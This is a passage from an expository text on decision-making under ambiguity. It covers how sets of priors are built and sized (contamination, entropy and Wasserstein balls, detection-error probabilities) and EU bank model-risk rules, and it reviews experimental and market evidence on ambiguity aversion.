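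A trading halt has probability zero under all four priors, so nothing is left after she drops those that it refutes, and both of Walley's rules leave her wholly uncertain. Pietro Ortoleva's 2012 paper *Modeling the Change of Paradigm* describes a person who revises her beliefs instead. She acts on one prior at a time but also has a second-order prior over the alternatives. If something happens to which her current prior gave a probability at or below some threshold, she

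1. multiplies the weight of each alternative by the probability it gave to what happened;
2. adopts the alternative with the highest product;
3. updates it by Bayes' rule.

Suppose each of the four priors assigns the same probabilities every month, and she gives C a weight of 0.5, B 0.3, A 0.15 and D 0.05. She starts with C, and the share falls. She multiplies each prior's weight by the probability it gave to the fall, which yields 0.1 for B, 0.05 for D, about 0.04 for A and zero for C. She therefore moves to B and expects a fall next month with probability 1/3. An investor who uses regular extension drops C and keeps the other three priors, so her probability of another fall ranges from 1/4 to 1. If she follows maxmin and owns the share, she acts as if another fall were certain.

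With a threshold of zero, the decision maker in Ortoleva's model departs from Bayes' rule only after events that her prior had ruled out. With a higher threshold, she may also change priors after events that were merely unlikely, and so abandon her plans. The model can handle a trading halt only if her second-order prior already gives some weight to a prior under which a halt is possible. Walley's rules don't require this, but after a halt they leave her with no view about what the share will do next.

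## Where the set of priors comes from

Every updating rule starts from a set of priors, and someone has to choose that set. Critics object that using a set instead of a single prior only moves the arbitrary choice up one level. A Bayesian manufacturer has to defend one probability of strong demand, and a maxmin manufacturer has to defend the lowest probability in his range. Because the break-even point is 0.4, either one reverses his decision if his number moves from 0.39 to 0.41. A second-order prior needs a defence too, and Savage warned in 1954 that probabilities of probabilities lead to an endless hierarchy.

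Defenders of multiple priors reply that people can often give better reasons for the limits of a range of probabilities than for any single point in it. How good those reasons are depends on how people build the set.

### Distance from a reference prior

Many methods start from one reference prior q and add every distribution close to it, but they measure closeness differently.

Peter Huber brought contamination into statistics in 1964. The set contains every distribution of the form

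p = (1 − ε) × q + ε × r,

where r can be any distribution at all. The number ε is the probability that q does not apply. An option's lowest expected utility over the set is 1 − ε times its expected utility under q, plus ε times the utility of its worst outcome. If the manufacturer's reference probability of strong demand is 0.45 and ε is 0.1, enlarging the works is worth at least 0.9 × 105 + 0.1 × 60 = 100.5, so he enlarges them.

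An entropy ball around a reference prior q contains every p whose relative entropy R(p, q), the penalty in multiplier preferences, is at most η. If p is true, each observation adds R(p, q) on average to the log odds in favour of p over q, so η limits how fast evidence against q would build up. If q gives an event a probability of one half, an η of 0.02 allows probabilities from about 0.4 to 0.6.

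A Wasserstein ball takes account of how far apart the outcomes are. Turning q into p requires moving probability from some outcomes to others. Each move is measured by the amount of probability times the distance it moves, and the Wasserstein distance is the smallest total that turns q into p. The ball contains every p within a distance δ of q. If the outcomes are share prices in dollars, δ is also in dollars. If a claim's payoff changes by at most $1 for each $1 change in the share price, its expected value under any prior in the ball is within δ of its expected value under q.

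### Which outcomes the set allows

Suppose a share will end at 90, 100 or 110, and the reference prior gives these prices probabilities of 0, ½ and ½. A put with a strike of 100 pays 10 if the share ends at 90 and nothing otherwise.

| Set around the reference prior | Highest probability of 90 | Highest expected payoff of the put |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy ball, any finite η | 0 | 0 |
| Contamination, ε = 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
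| Wasserstein ball, δ = 1 | 0.1 | 1 |

Any p that gives 90 a positive probability has infinite relative entropy, so it lies outside every entropy ball. A Wasserstein ball can include such a p, since moving a probability of 0.1 from 100 to 90 changes the distribution by a Wasserstein distance of 0.1 × 10 = 1.

The reference prior also rules out a crash to 50. Contamination allows this crash a probability of up to 0.1, the same as for the mild fall. The Wasserstein ball allows only 0.02, because the probability has to be moved 50 dollars.

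Every prior in an entropy ball gives zero probability to any outcome that has zero probability under the reference prior, but some can raise a tiny probability a great deal. If the reference prior gave the price of 90 a probability of one in a million, a ball with an η of 0.02 would include priors that give it almost 0.3 per cent, about 3,000 times as much.

The choice of distance measure therefore also settles the dispute over null events. The reference prior dominates every entropy ball around it. If the share can end at any price in an interval, the contamination set and the Wasserstein ball contain, for each price, a distribution that gives that price positive probability, so both sets are nondominated. An entropy ball around the Black–Scholes prior with a volatility of 20 per cent contains no prior with a different constant volatility. An investor who mainly doubts the volatility cannot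 express that doubt with such a ball, however large it is.

This matters when the reference prior is a record of past data. If an investor uses the last 250 daily returns as her reference, an entropy ball changes how often each of them occurs but never includes a fall larger than the worst on record, while a Wasserstein ball does. Peyman Mohajerin Esfahani and Daniel Kuhn showed in 2018 how to choose the radius δ so that the ball contains the true distribution with a stated confidence. But this radius shrinks very slowly as data accumulate when there are many unknown quantities. For ten shares, halving it takes about 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as much data.

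### Sets that come from data

A confidence region contains every parameter value that a statistical test does not reject. Its size parameter is the confidence level, the share of samples in which the method captures the true value. Suppose the manufacturer finds records of 400 similar firms, of which 180 met strong demand. The 95 per cent region for the probability runs from 0.401 to 0.499, so under maxmin he enlarges his works. The 99 per cent region runs from 0.386 to 0.514, so he does not, and the records give no reason to choose one level over the other.

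A region also covers only the uncertainty that the model allows for. If a year of daily returns gives a volatility estimate of 20 per cent, the 95 per cent region runs from about 18.2 to 21.8 per cent, which puts the price of the one-year call between 7.25 and 8.68. That price range assumes that next year's volatility will equal last year's.

Keeping every prior that makes the data at least a tenth as probable as the best-fitting prior does is one case of the likelihood threshold, which Epstein and Schneider proposed in their 2007 paper *Learning under Ambiguity*. Their rule replaces the tenth with any fraction α from 0 to 1. For the coin that landed heads 70 times in 100, the learner keeps:

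| α | Probabilities of heads that remain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 only |
| 0.5 | 0.64 to 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 to 0.79 |
| 0 | all |

The number α measures how readily she gives up a prior that fits the data less well than the best one. In large samples with one unknown parameter, an α of about 0.15 gives the 95 per cent confidence region, so choosing α is a matter of convention, like choosing a confidence level. She applies the threshold to the original set each time, so a prior she has dropped can return if later data favour it.

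Some features cannot be learned from the data. In Lim's example, the policy's effect in the target population lies within 1 of its effect in the study population. A larger study measures the study effect more precisely but gives no information about the difference between the two effects within that margin. A common approach uses one prior for the study effect and allows every distribution of the difference within the margin. If the study effect is −2 or 2 with equal probability, the average effect in the target population can be anything from −1 to 1, and doubling the margin doubles that range.

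Occasionally the known facts determine the set of priors, with no size parameter to choose. In the earthquake problem of Blanchet and colleagues, the set for the equal plan contains every joint distribution that gives each building a two-thirds chance of surviving. The probability that all three collapse is 1/27 if the collapses are independent, but it can be anything from 0 to 1/3 within the set. The planner doesn't have to pick an arbitrary size, but the range is wide, and she still has to trust the figure of two thirds.

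A person can also doubt one part of her model when the error is in another. *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* separates likelihoods, which give the probability of data for each parameter value, from priors over the parameters. An investor may accept that returns are normally distributed but be unsure of their mean, or she may doubt that they are normally distributed. Every set in the coin example assumes that the tosses are independent with a fixed bias, so none of them protects against that assumption being false.

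### Detection-error probabilities

Hansen and Sargent set the size of an entropy penalty by asking how easily data could distinguish the alternative from the reference model. A statistician with n observations must decide which of the two models produced them, and she picks the one that makes the data more probable. The detection-error probability is the average of the chance that she picks the alternative when the reference is true and the chance that she picks the reference when the alternative is true. It is one half if the models are identical and close to zero if the data easily separate them.

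In the reference model, a share's annual return is normal with a mean of 5 per cent and a standard deviation of 20 per cent. The alternative has the same standard deviation but a mean of zero. The statistician has 100 independent annual returns.

1. Because the standard deviations are equal, the data are more probable under the model whose mean is closer to the sample average. She picks the reference model if the average is above 2.5 per cent.
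2. The sample average has a standard deviation of 20/√100 = 2 percentage points.
3. If the reference model is true, she errs when the average falls below 2.5, which is 2.5/2 = 1.25 standard deviations below its mean. The probability of that is N(−1.25) = 0.106.
4. By symmetry she errs equally often if the alternative is true, so the detection-error probability is 10.6 per cent.

For any two normal models with the same standard deviation, the formula is

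detection-error probability = N(−√n × difference in means/(2 × standard deviation)).

With 25 years of data the figure is 27 per cent, and with 400 years it is 0.6 per cent. Economists often guard against alternatives with a detection-error probability of at least 10 or 20 per cent. With a 10 per cent threshold, an investor with a century of data should allow for a mean return slightly below zero. With a 20 per cent threshold, the lowest mean she considers is 1.6 per cent.

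Hansen, Sargent and Wang used these probabilities in *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing with Filtering* to restrict the one parameter that governs a planner's taste for robustness. Hansen and Sargent (2010) recommend them in *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics* to keep that taste empirically plausible. The method turns an abstract λ or η into an error rate that people can discuss, although the cut-off remains a convention. Ease of detection is also an imperfect guide to which alternatives matter, since an easily detected one may still matter if nobody has collected the data yet, and an undetectable one may do no harm.

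### Model risk in European bank rules

European Union law requires banks to use a set of models. Banks record many assets at fair value, an estimate of the current market price. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/101* (2016), they must also work out a lower, prudent value, and they deduct the difference from their core capital. One part of that difference covers model risk, which arises when market participants use different models or calibrations and there is no firm price at which the bank could sell. The bank has to

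1. value the position under a range of suitable models and calibrations, where possible;
2. find the point in that range at which it is 90 per cent confident that it could sell at that price or better;
3. combine the adjustments for its different models, with a formula that reduces their total.

Under the simpler of the two permitted formulas, the bank deducts half of each adjustment. Suppose it owns Cont's knock-out call, worth 2.73 under the Dupire model and 1.63 under the jump model, and records it at 2.73. If it considers all sale prices between those two values equally likely, it can be 90 per cent confident of getting at least 1.74. That is 0.99 less than the recorded value, so the bank deducts about 0.50.

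The rule requires 90 per cent confidence, so it differs from a worst-case rule, which would value the call at 1.63. That confidence level depends on probabilities over sale prices, which the regulation does not fix. If the bank believes that buyers will pay either 2.73 or 1.63 and gives the lower price a 5 per cent chance, it can be 90 per cent confident of getting 2.73 and needs no adjustment. If it gives the lower price a 15 per cent chance, the prudent value drops to 1.63. The regress objection is strong here because the amount of capital the bank must hold depends on a second-order prior.

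A bank that cannot produce a range of valuations uses expert judgement instead. It must consider how complex the products are, how many mathematical approaches exist and whether the products carry risks that nobody can hedge. It must also tell its supervisor and check each year that the method is prudent, by comparing it with the range method on a sample of models. Banks with less than €15 billion of assets and liabilities at fair value may instead deduct 0.1 per cent of the total. Clancy (2026), in *Illiquid assets pricing still needs expert judgement, say banks*, reported that banks were still saying this in June 2026.

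The Commission changed one size parameter during the market turmoil of 2020. Until the end of that year, banks using the simpler formula kept 34 per cent of each adjustment instead of 50, so the deduction on the call would have been 0.34. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts these standards, has since consulted on further changes, but in September 2026 its *Regulatory Technical Standards on prudent valuation* still listed the amendment of April 2020 as the latest.

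### Is a set less fragile than a single prior?

The best evidence that detection-error probability can determine the set of priors comes from a puzzle about American share prices. Thomas Tallarini showed in 2000 that a standard model could match the reward investors get for bearing risk, but only with extreme risk aversion. The risk aversion required also depended on the model of consumption. In QuantEcon's online lecture *Doubts or Variability?*, the coefficient is about 50 if shocks to consumption are permanent and about 75 if consumption returns to a trend. Barillas, Hansen and Sargent (2009), in *Doubts or Variability?*, interpreted the same parameter as a measure of doubt about the model and set it by detection-error probability. At any given detection-error probability, the two consumption models gave almost identical asset prices, so an economist who fixes how much doubt is reasonable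 no longer has to know which of the two is right.

That success depends on a long record that bears on the doubt in question, and rare disasters lack such a record. Suppose the reference probability of disaster is 1 per cent a year and the investor has a century of data. With a cut-off of 20 per cent, the investor allows for a disaster probability of up to about 3.5 per cent, and with a cut-off of 10 per cent, up to about 5 per cent. In a simple model where a probability of 1 per cent adds 2.7 points to the equity premium, these probabilities add about 9 and 13 points. The choice between two reasonable cut-offs therefore changes the premium by about 4 points, which is more than the 2.7 points that disasters add under the reference prior.

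Contamination is just as sensitive to the choice of ε when the worst outcome is very bad. Suppose enlarging the works could lead to ruin, with a loss of 10,000. An ε of 0.1 per cent lowers the value of enlarging by about 10, and an ε of 1 per cent lowers it by about 100. Hardly anyone could justify choosing one ε over the other.

The effect of enlarging the set also depends on the decision rule. Under maxmin, a larger set can reverse a strict preference. Under the unanimity rule it never does, though it may leave a person unable to rank two options she could rank before. Blanchet and colleagues prove that, for convex and suitably closed sets, one set contains another exactly when it gives at least as high a worst-case expected loss for every loss function. Enlarging such a set therefore always raises the worst-case expected loss for some decision.

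For a particular decision, though, one can avoid choosing the size by working out how large the set must be before the choice changes. The manufacturer stops enlarging his works when the set includes a probability of 0.4:

| Set | Size at which it reaches 0.4 from a reference of 0.45 | Size at which it reaches 0.4 from a reference of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | ε = 0.11 | ε = 0.20 |
| Entropy ball | η = 0.005 | η = 0.020 |
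| Wasserstein ball, with distance in earnings | δ = 5 | δ = 10 |

Knight's manufacturer then only has to judge whether his doubts are larger or smaller than these figures. This is often easy. If the break-even probability were 0.1, contamination would change his mind only if he thought it more likely than not that his forecast does not apply. Here it is hard, because telling 0.45 from 0.4 with a detection-error probability of 10 per cent would take about 640 comparable cases, and he has none.

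## What experiments and market data show

Decision theorists disagree about how people should choose when the evidence allows a range of priors, but experiments and market data can show how people do choose. Aversion to unknown odds, called ambiguity aversion, may appear in a laboratory without affecting any market price, and it may be a mistake even when it does affect prices. The evidence for it therefore has to be weighed separately from the evidence about prices and from any judgment about whether it is reasonable.

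### How many people are ambiguity averse

Dimmock, Kouwenberg and colleagues (2013), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Household Portfolio Choice*, put a version of Ellsberg's question to more than 3,000 Americans in a representative internet panel. Each person could win $15 by drawing a purple ball from one of two boxes of 100 purple and orange balls. One box held 50 purple balls and the other an undisclosed number. The next round offered a known box with fewer purple balls if the person had chosen the known box, and more if she had chosen the unknown one. After up to four rounds, her answers showed roughly what known chance of winning she liked as much as the unknown box.

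That chance was below one half for 52 per cent of people, which means they were ambiguity averse. It was one half for 10 per cent and higher for the 38 per cent who preferred the unknown box. People could not pick the winning colour, so someone who expected more purple balls would also appear to seek ambiguity. But a separate group of 250 who could pick the colour gave similar answers on average. The answers were noisy, with 30 per cent of people contradicting themselves on one check question and 14 per cent on another.

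Other experiments find less ambiguity aversion. In *Ambiguity attitudes and social interactions*, Charness, Karni and Levin (2013) found that a large majority of subjects were ambiguity-neutral and only a few were averse. Among the 73 people in *Testosterone and Cortisol Jointly Predict the Ambiguity Premium in an Ellsberg-Urns Experiment*, the most common price difference between a bet with known odds and one with unknown odds was zero, and the average was 7.5 per cent.

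The way experimenters pay subjects can hide some ambiguity aversion. If they pay for one decision picked at random, a subject can bet on red from the unknown urn in one decision and on black in another, and the random pick then hedges her bets as Raiffa's coin flip does. *Randomize at your own Risk* reports that about half of the ambiguity-averse subjects treated their choices as a single problem, as this hedge requires, and the other half treated each choice separately.

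People other than students also show ambiguity aversion. The review *Ambiguity aversion* cites studies that found it in children from the age of 10, and at similar levels in entrepreneurs, managers and employees. Farmers in Ethiopia were about as averse as Dutch students.

### Unlikely gains and losses

Ellsberg's urns offer gains with moderate probabilities, and people react differently to other bets. *Ambiguity attitudes* (Trautmann and van de Kuilen, 2015) reviews the experiments. People tend to avoid ambiguity when a gain is likely or a loss is unlikely, but they often seek it when a gain is unlikely or a loss is moderately or highly likely. However, some large cross-country comparisons find weaker aversion for losses but little outright ambiguity seeking.

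Maxmin cannot produce this pattern. If the set of priors includes the one a neutral person would use, the worst-case value can never exceed that person's valuation. Alpha-maxmin can produce most of it. Suppose the set is a contamination set in which the reference prior applies with probability 0.6 and anything may happen otherwise, and α, the weight on the worst case, is also 0.6. A bet that pays on an event with reference probability p is then valued as if the chance of winning were known to be 0.6p + 0.16. If the event brings a loss instead, the bet is valued as if the chance of losing were 0.6p + 0.24.

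| Reference probability | Chance she acts on for a gain | Chance she acts on for a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.22 (seeks ambiguity) | 0.30 (avoids it) |
| 0.5 | 0.46 (avoids it) | 0.54 (avoids it) |
| 0.9 | 0.70 (avoids it) | 0.78 (seeks it) |

The decision maker responds too little to differences in likelihood because every unknown chance moves partway towards the middle. She would seek ambiguity for even-chance losses as well only if α were lower for losses than for gains.

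The pattern matters for theories of asset prices that rely on rare disasters. A disaster is an unlikely loss, and experiments usually find ambiguity aversion for unlikely losses. But an urn with an even chance of a gain is poor evidence that people are averse to ambiguity about disasters.

### Ambiguity and compound lotteries

A compound lottery is a lottery whose prize is another lottery. Halevy (2007), in *Ellsberg Revisited*, tested whether people who dislike ambiguity also mishandle compound lotteries. He recruited 104 people at the University of British Columbia, and later 38 more for ten times the stakes. Each subject bet on the colour of a ball from each of four urns, which all held ten red or black balls:

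- urn 1 held five of each colour;
- urn 2 held an unknown mix;
- for urn 3, a ticket drawn from eleven, numbered 0 to 10, fixed the number of red balls;
- urn 4 was all red or all black, with equal chances.

The subject chose a colour for each urn and then named the lowest price at which she would sell the bet. A computer generated a random offer and bought the bet if the offer was higher than her price.

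Anyone who multiplies out the probabilities should value urns 1, 3 and 4 equally, since each gives an even chance of winning. With a $20 prize, the average prices were $8.37 for urn 1, $6.66 for urn 2, $7.25 for urn 3 and $7.74 for urn 4. Halevy called subjects ambiguity neutral if they gave urns 1 and 2 the same price. He found that almost exactly these subjects also gave the compound lotteries, urns 3 and 4, the same price as urn 1.

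In *Experiments on Compound Risk in Relation to Simple Risk and to Ambiguity* (2015), Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido repeated the test in Paris with a €50 prize and urns of two balls. Their 115 subjects included 75 students from an elite engineering school. A participant filled the ambiguous urn by drawing two balls, without looking, from a bag of 12 whose mix was undisclosed.

| Attitude to ambiguity | Prices compound lotteries like simple ones | Halevy | Abdellaoui and colleagues |
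|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | yes | 22 | 13 |
| Neutral | no | 6 | 17 |
| Not neutral | yes | 1 | 4 |
| Not neutral | no | 113 | 81 |

In Halevy's data, 22 of the 23 people who handled compound lotteries correctly were ambiguity neutral. In Paris, 13 of 17 were. The other four, who were ambiguity averse, were all engineers. Four people is a small group, and the difference from Halevy's single case is only weakly significant. There is a clear difference, however, in how many ambiguity-neutral subjects got the compound lotteries wrong: 17 of 30 in Paris, against 6 of 28 in Halevy's data. Being ambiguity neutral therefore does not guarantee that someone handles compound lotteries correctly.

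Berger and Bosetti (2016), in *Ellsberg Re-revisited*, explain part of the disagreement. When the arithmetic was simple, most of their subjects, who were students and policy makers, multiplied stated probabilities correctly, but they were not ambiguity neutral when they had to judge for themselves which probabilities applied. This is close to what Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji intended for the smooth model, where the second-order prior is a personal judgment.

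### Which decision rules fit the choices

Halevy also sorted his subjects by the theory that best matched their prices for urns 1, 3 and 4. Gilboa and Schmeidler's version of maxmin applies expected utility to known probabilities, so it predicts equal prices for these three urns and a lower one for urn 2. Of the 142 subjects, one fitted maxmin and 25 fitted expected utility.

A person who also applies the smooth model's concave φ to stated probabilities will prefer urn 1 to urn 3 and urn 3 to urn 4. If φ is the square root, she values urn 3 as much as a known 0.42 chance of winning, and urn 4 as much as a 0.25 chance. Halevy put 58 people in this group and another 58 under Uzi Segal's theory, in which urns 1 and 4 are equally good and an ambiguity-averse person likes urn 3 less. The classification is rough because 47 subjects ranked the urns in an order that fits none of the theories, and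 Halevy assigned them to the nearest one by allowing for error.

In *Estimating ambiguity aversion in a portfolio choice experiment* (2014), Ahn, Choi and colleagues had 154 subjects divide a budget among three claims in each of 50 rounds, with prices that changed from round to round. Each claim paid out in a different state. One state had a known probability of 1/3, and the other two had unknown probabilities that summed to 2/3. A subject who bought equal amounts of the claims on those two states had no exposure to ambiguity.

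The rules differ in how often she should do that. Under alpha-maxmin over the whole range, the ambiguous state with the higher payoff gets a weight of 2/3 × (1 − α) and the one with the lower payoff 2/3 × α. Starting from equal amounts, moving a little money into claim 1 helps only if

(1 − α)/(price of claim 1) > α/(price of claim 3).

With α at 0.6, she therefore holds equal amounts whenever the ratio of the two prices is between 2/3 and 3/2. A smooth φ has no such kink, so she would hold equal amounts only when the two prices are the same, which almost never happens with random prices.

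Leaving aside fully safe and extreme portfolios, 32 per cent of choices split almost evenly between the two ambiguous claims, compared with 26 and 28 per cent for the pairs that included the state with a known probability. This bunching near equal amounts favours the kinked rules over the smooth one, but it also occurred where only one claim was ambiguous. Ahn and colleagues attribute the bunching in those pairs to pessimism, a tendency to give the worst outcomes too much weight even when the probabilities are known.

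The estimated α did not differ significantly from one half for 101 of the 154 subjects. At one half, alpha-maxmin coincides with expected utility in this design. Of the rest, 38 were ambiguity averse and 15 ambiguity seeking. When Ahn and colleagues also allowed for pessimism, expected utility still described 64 per cent of subjects acceptably, and only about one in ten were significantly averse to ambiguity.

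Halevy found only 20 per cent of subjects neutral to ambiguity, fewer than Ahn and colleagues did, and much of the gap comes from how they defined neutrality. Halevy counted any difference in price as a departure from neutrality, so a subject who priced two urns at $1.00 and $0.99 was not neutral. Ahn and colleagues allowed for mistakes and required statistical evidence of a departure, and 50 choices may not be enough to detect mild aversion in someone who chooses inconsistently. The true share of averse people probably lies between the two counts.

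No subject had an α of 1, which corresponds to maxmin over every possible mix. This rules out the most cautious version of maxmin but not maxmin with a smaller set of priors. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues found similar results in a 2026 portfolio experiment, where α was usually just above one half.

Berger and Bosetti found that their subjects had decreasing absolute ambiguity aversion, meaning they minded unknown odds less when every outcome improved by the same amount. This counts against maxmin, multiplier preferences and the smooth model with an exponential φ, because if utility equals money, such an improvement does not change ambiguity aversion under any of them.

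The unanimity rule has had the least testing. Ahn and colleagues found that cutting each budget by about 5 per cent would, on average, remove every inconsistency in a subject's choices, so most people behaved as if they had a complete ranking. But their subjects had to submit a portfolio in every round, with no option to decline the comparison and no status quo to fall back on, so the design could hardly have detected the behaviour that Bewley describes. The 2025 *Difficult Decisions* experiments did find signs that people sometimes cannot rank their options.

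### Who holds shares

Dow and Werlang's no-trade range suggests that ambiguity-averse people will more often stay out of the stock market. Dimmock and colleagues compared their panel members' answers with their holdings. About 23 per cent held shares outside workplace pension plans. After allowing for wealth, income, education, risk aversion, trust and financial literacy, a rise of one standard deviation in ambiguity aversion went with a fall of 2.0 percentage points in that figure, a relative fall of 8.6 per cent. A difference in wealth of about $238,000 has the same effect. Among people with at least $500 in financial assets, of whom 37 per cent held shares, the fall was 3.3 points. The share of financial assets held in stocks was also lower, by 7.1 per cent.

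Two further results make it less likely that the measure reflects ordinary risk aversion. Ambiguity-averse people owned fewer foreign shares and more shares in their own employer, which are presumably more familiar. Risk aversion should have the opposite effect, because foreign shares spread risk and an employer's shares concentrate it. Ambiguity-averse people were also more likely to sell shares during the financial crisis. The link between ambiguity aversion and share ownership was almost 29 per cent stronger among people who answered the check questions consistently, as one would expect if careless answers obscure a real relationship.

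The effect explains only a small part of why most Americans own no shares. If it were the same at every level of ambiguity aversion, making everyone two standard deviations less averse would raise share ownership from 23 to about 27 per cent.

Other studies have found less evidence of a link. An earlier Dutch survey by Dimmock, Kouwenberg and Peter Wakker found a significant one only among people who thought they knew little about future returns. Kanin Anantanasuwong, Kouwenberg, Mitchell and Peijnenburg measured attitudes to real investments instead of urns, and Fair Observer's *How ambiguity aversion affects investment choices* quotes their conclusion that aversion had no significant effect on whether people held them. Trautmann and van de Kuilen call the evidence on behaviour outside the laboratory limited and the results mixed. Studies of farmers give some support, and *Ambiguity aversion*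 cites work in Peru and Laos that links ambiguity aversion to caution about new technologies and new varieties of rice.

### The ambiguity premium in share prices

Even if many people are ambiguity averse, prices need not reflect the average person's attitude to ambiguity. Peter Bossaerts, Paolo Ghirardato, Serena Guarnaschelli and William Zame ran laboratory markets in which, as Ahn and colleagues describe them, sufficiently averse traders refused to hold ambiguous securities, leaving the other traders to hold the entire supply. If 40 of 100 equally risk-averse investors stay out of the stock market, each of the other 60 holds two thirds more stock, and in a standard model the reward for bearing risk rises by two thirds. Ambiguity aversion would then raise the equity premium even though no shareholder is ambiguity averse.

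Daehee Jeong, Hwagyun Kim and Joon Park estimated a multiple-prior model of the whole market in *Does ambiguity matter?* (2015). They concluded that ambiguity aversion could explain up to 45 per cent of the average equity premium. Allowing for ambiguity aversion also lowered the risk aversion needed to fit the data, from a range of 7.4–15 to a range of 1–8.

In the simplest model of this kind, an investor keeps all her wealth in shares and doubts only their average growth. The premium she requires is

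γ × σ² + κ × σ,

where γ is her risk aversion, σ is the volatility of shares and κ is the largest error in growth she allows for, per unit of volatility. If the premium is 6 percentage points, volatility is 20 per cent and ambiguity accounts for 45 per cent, then 2.7 points come from ambiguity and 3.3 from risk. She acts as if the average return were 2.7 points lower than her reference model implies. With a century of annual returns, the detection-error probability for that difference is 25 per cent, so even the highest estimate implies a modest amount of doubt.

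Economists can separate the ambiguity and risk terms only because the two grow at different rates as volatility rises. If volatility doubles to 40 per cent, the ambiguity term doubles while the risk term quadruples, for a premium of 18.6 points. If risk alone explained the 6 points, the premium would rise to 24. Estimating the split requires knowing how average returns vary with volatility, but even the overall average return is hard to estimate. The 45 per cent is also the upper limit of a range.

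Ronald Gallant, Mohammad Jahan-Parvar and Hening Liu (2019) fitted versions of the smooth model to American consumption and share returns, and found that models with ambiguity, learning and changing volatility did better than a leading model without ambiguity. Menachem Brenner and Yehuda Izhakian (2018) measured ambiguity from intraday share prices. They found that investors dislike ambiguity when they think gains are likely and like it when they think losses are likely. Laboratory experiments show a similar pattern, which most pricing models ignore.

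None of these results proves that investors are ambiguity averse. A Bayesian who was more risk averse, or who really believed in the lower growth rate, could pay the same prices. Economists who interpret the estimates as ambiguity have to assume that investors have the reference model in mind but doubt it.

### Is the aversion a mistake?

Training in mathematics does not seem to remove ambiguity aversion. The Parisian engineering students were less often ambiguity-neutral than the other students (20 against 37.5 per cent) and no better at compound lotteries. In the American panel, too, college graduates were more averse than other respondents. These results count against the view that ambiguity aversion is only a failure to multiply probabilities, which most people would want to correct once they saw the error. Halevy's finding of a close link between the two supports that view.

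Teaching people the relevant argument has a larger effect. *Learning about the Ellsberg Paradox reduces, but does not abolish, ambiguity aversion* reports the result stated in its title. Abdellaoui and colleagues cite later work by Halevy in which 20 to 30 per cent of subjects remained non-neutral after learning to reduce compound lotteries. In Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang's experiment, many people who had heard both sides of the coin-flip argument also gave up the known urn when they could use the coin.

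Much of the ambiguity aversion in a typical experiment is probably confusion, and a smaller part survives explanation. Gilboa and his colleagues would call that remainder subjectively rational, because others cannot convince people who remain averse that they are wrong. A Bayesian can reply that people also persist in real errors. Experiments can measure how many people change their minds, but someone who rejects the sure-thing principle after careful thought has not shown that it is a bad principle.

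### What choices reveal about null events

These data provide very little evidence on whether priors share null events. In the experiment of Ahn and colleagues, as with Ellsberg's urn, an alpha-maxmin agent with an α of 0.6 who allows every probability from 0 to 2/3 for an ambiguous state makes the same choices as a strict maxmin agent who allows only those between 0.27 and 0.40. Yet only the strict maxmin agent's priors share null events, because some of the alpha-maxmin agent's priors give a state zero probability.

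Urn experiments also cannot test whether a set of priors is nondominated, because urns have finitely many states. Estimates from share prices cannot test this either, because the researcher's choice of model already determines the answer. In Jeong, Kim and Park's model, for example, the priors differ in growth but not in volatility, so they are equivalent over any finite period by assumption.
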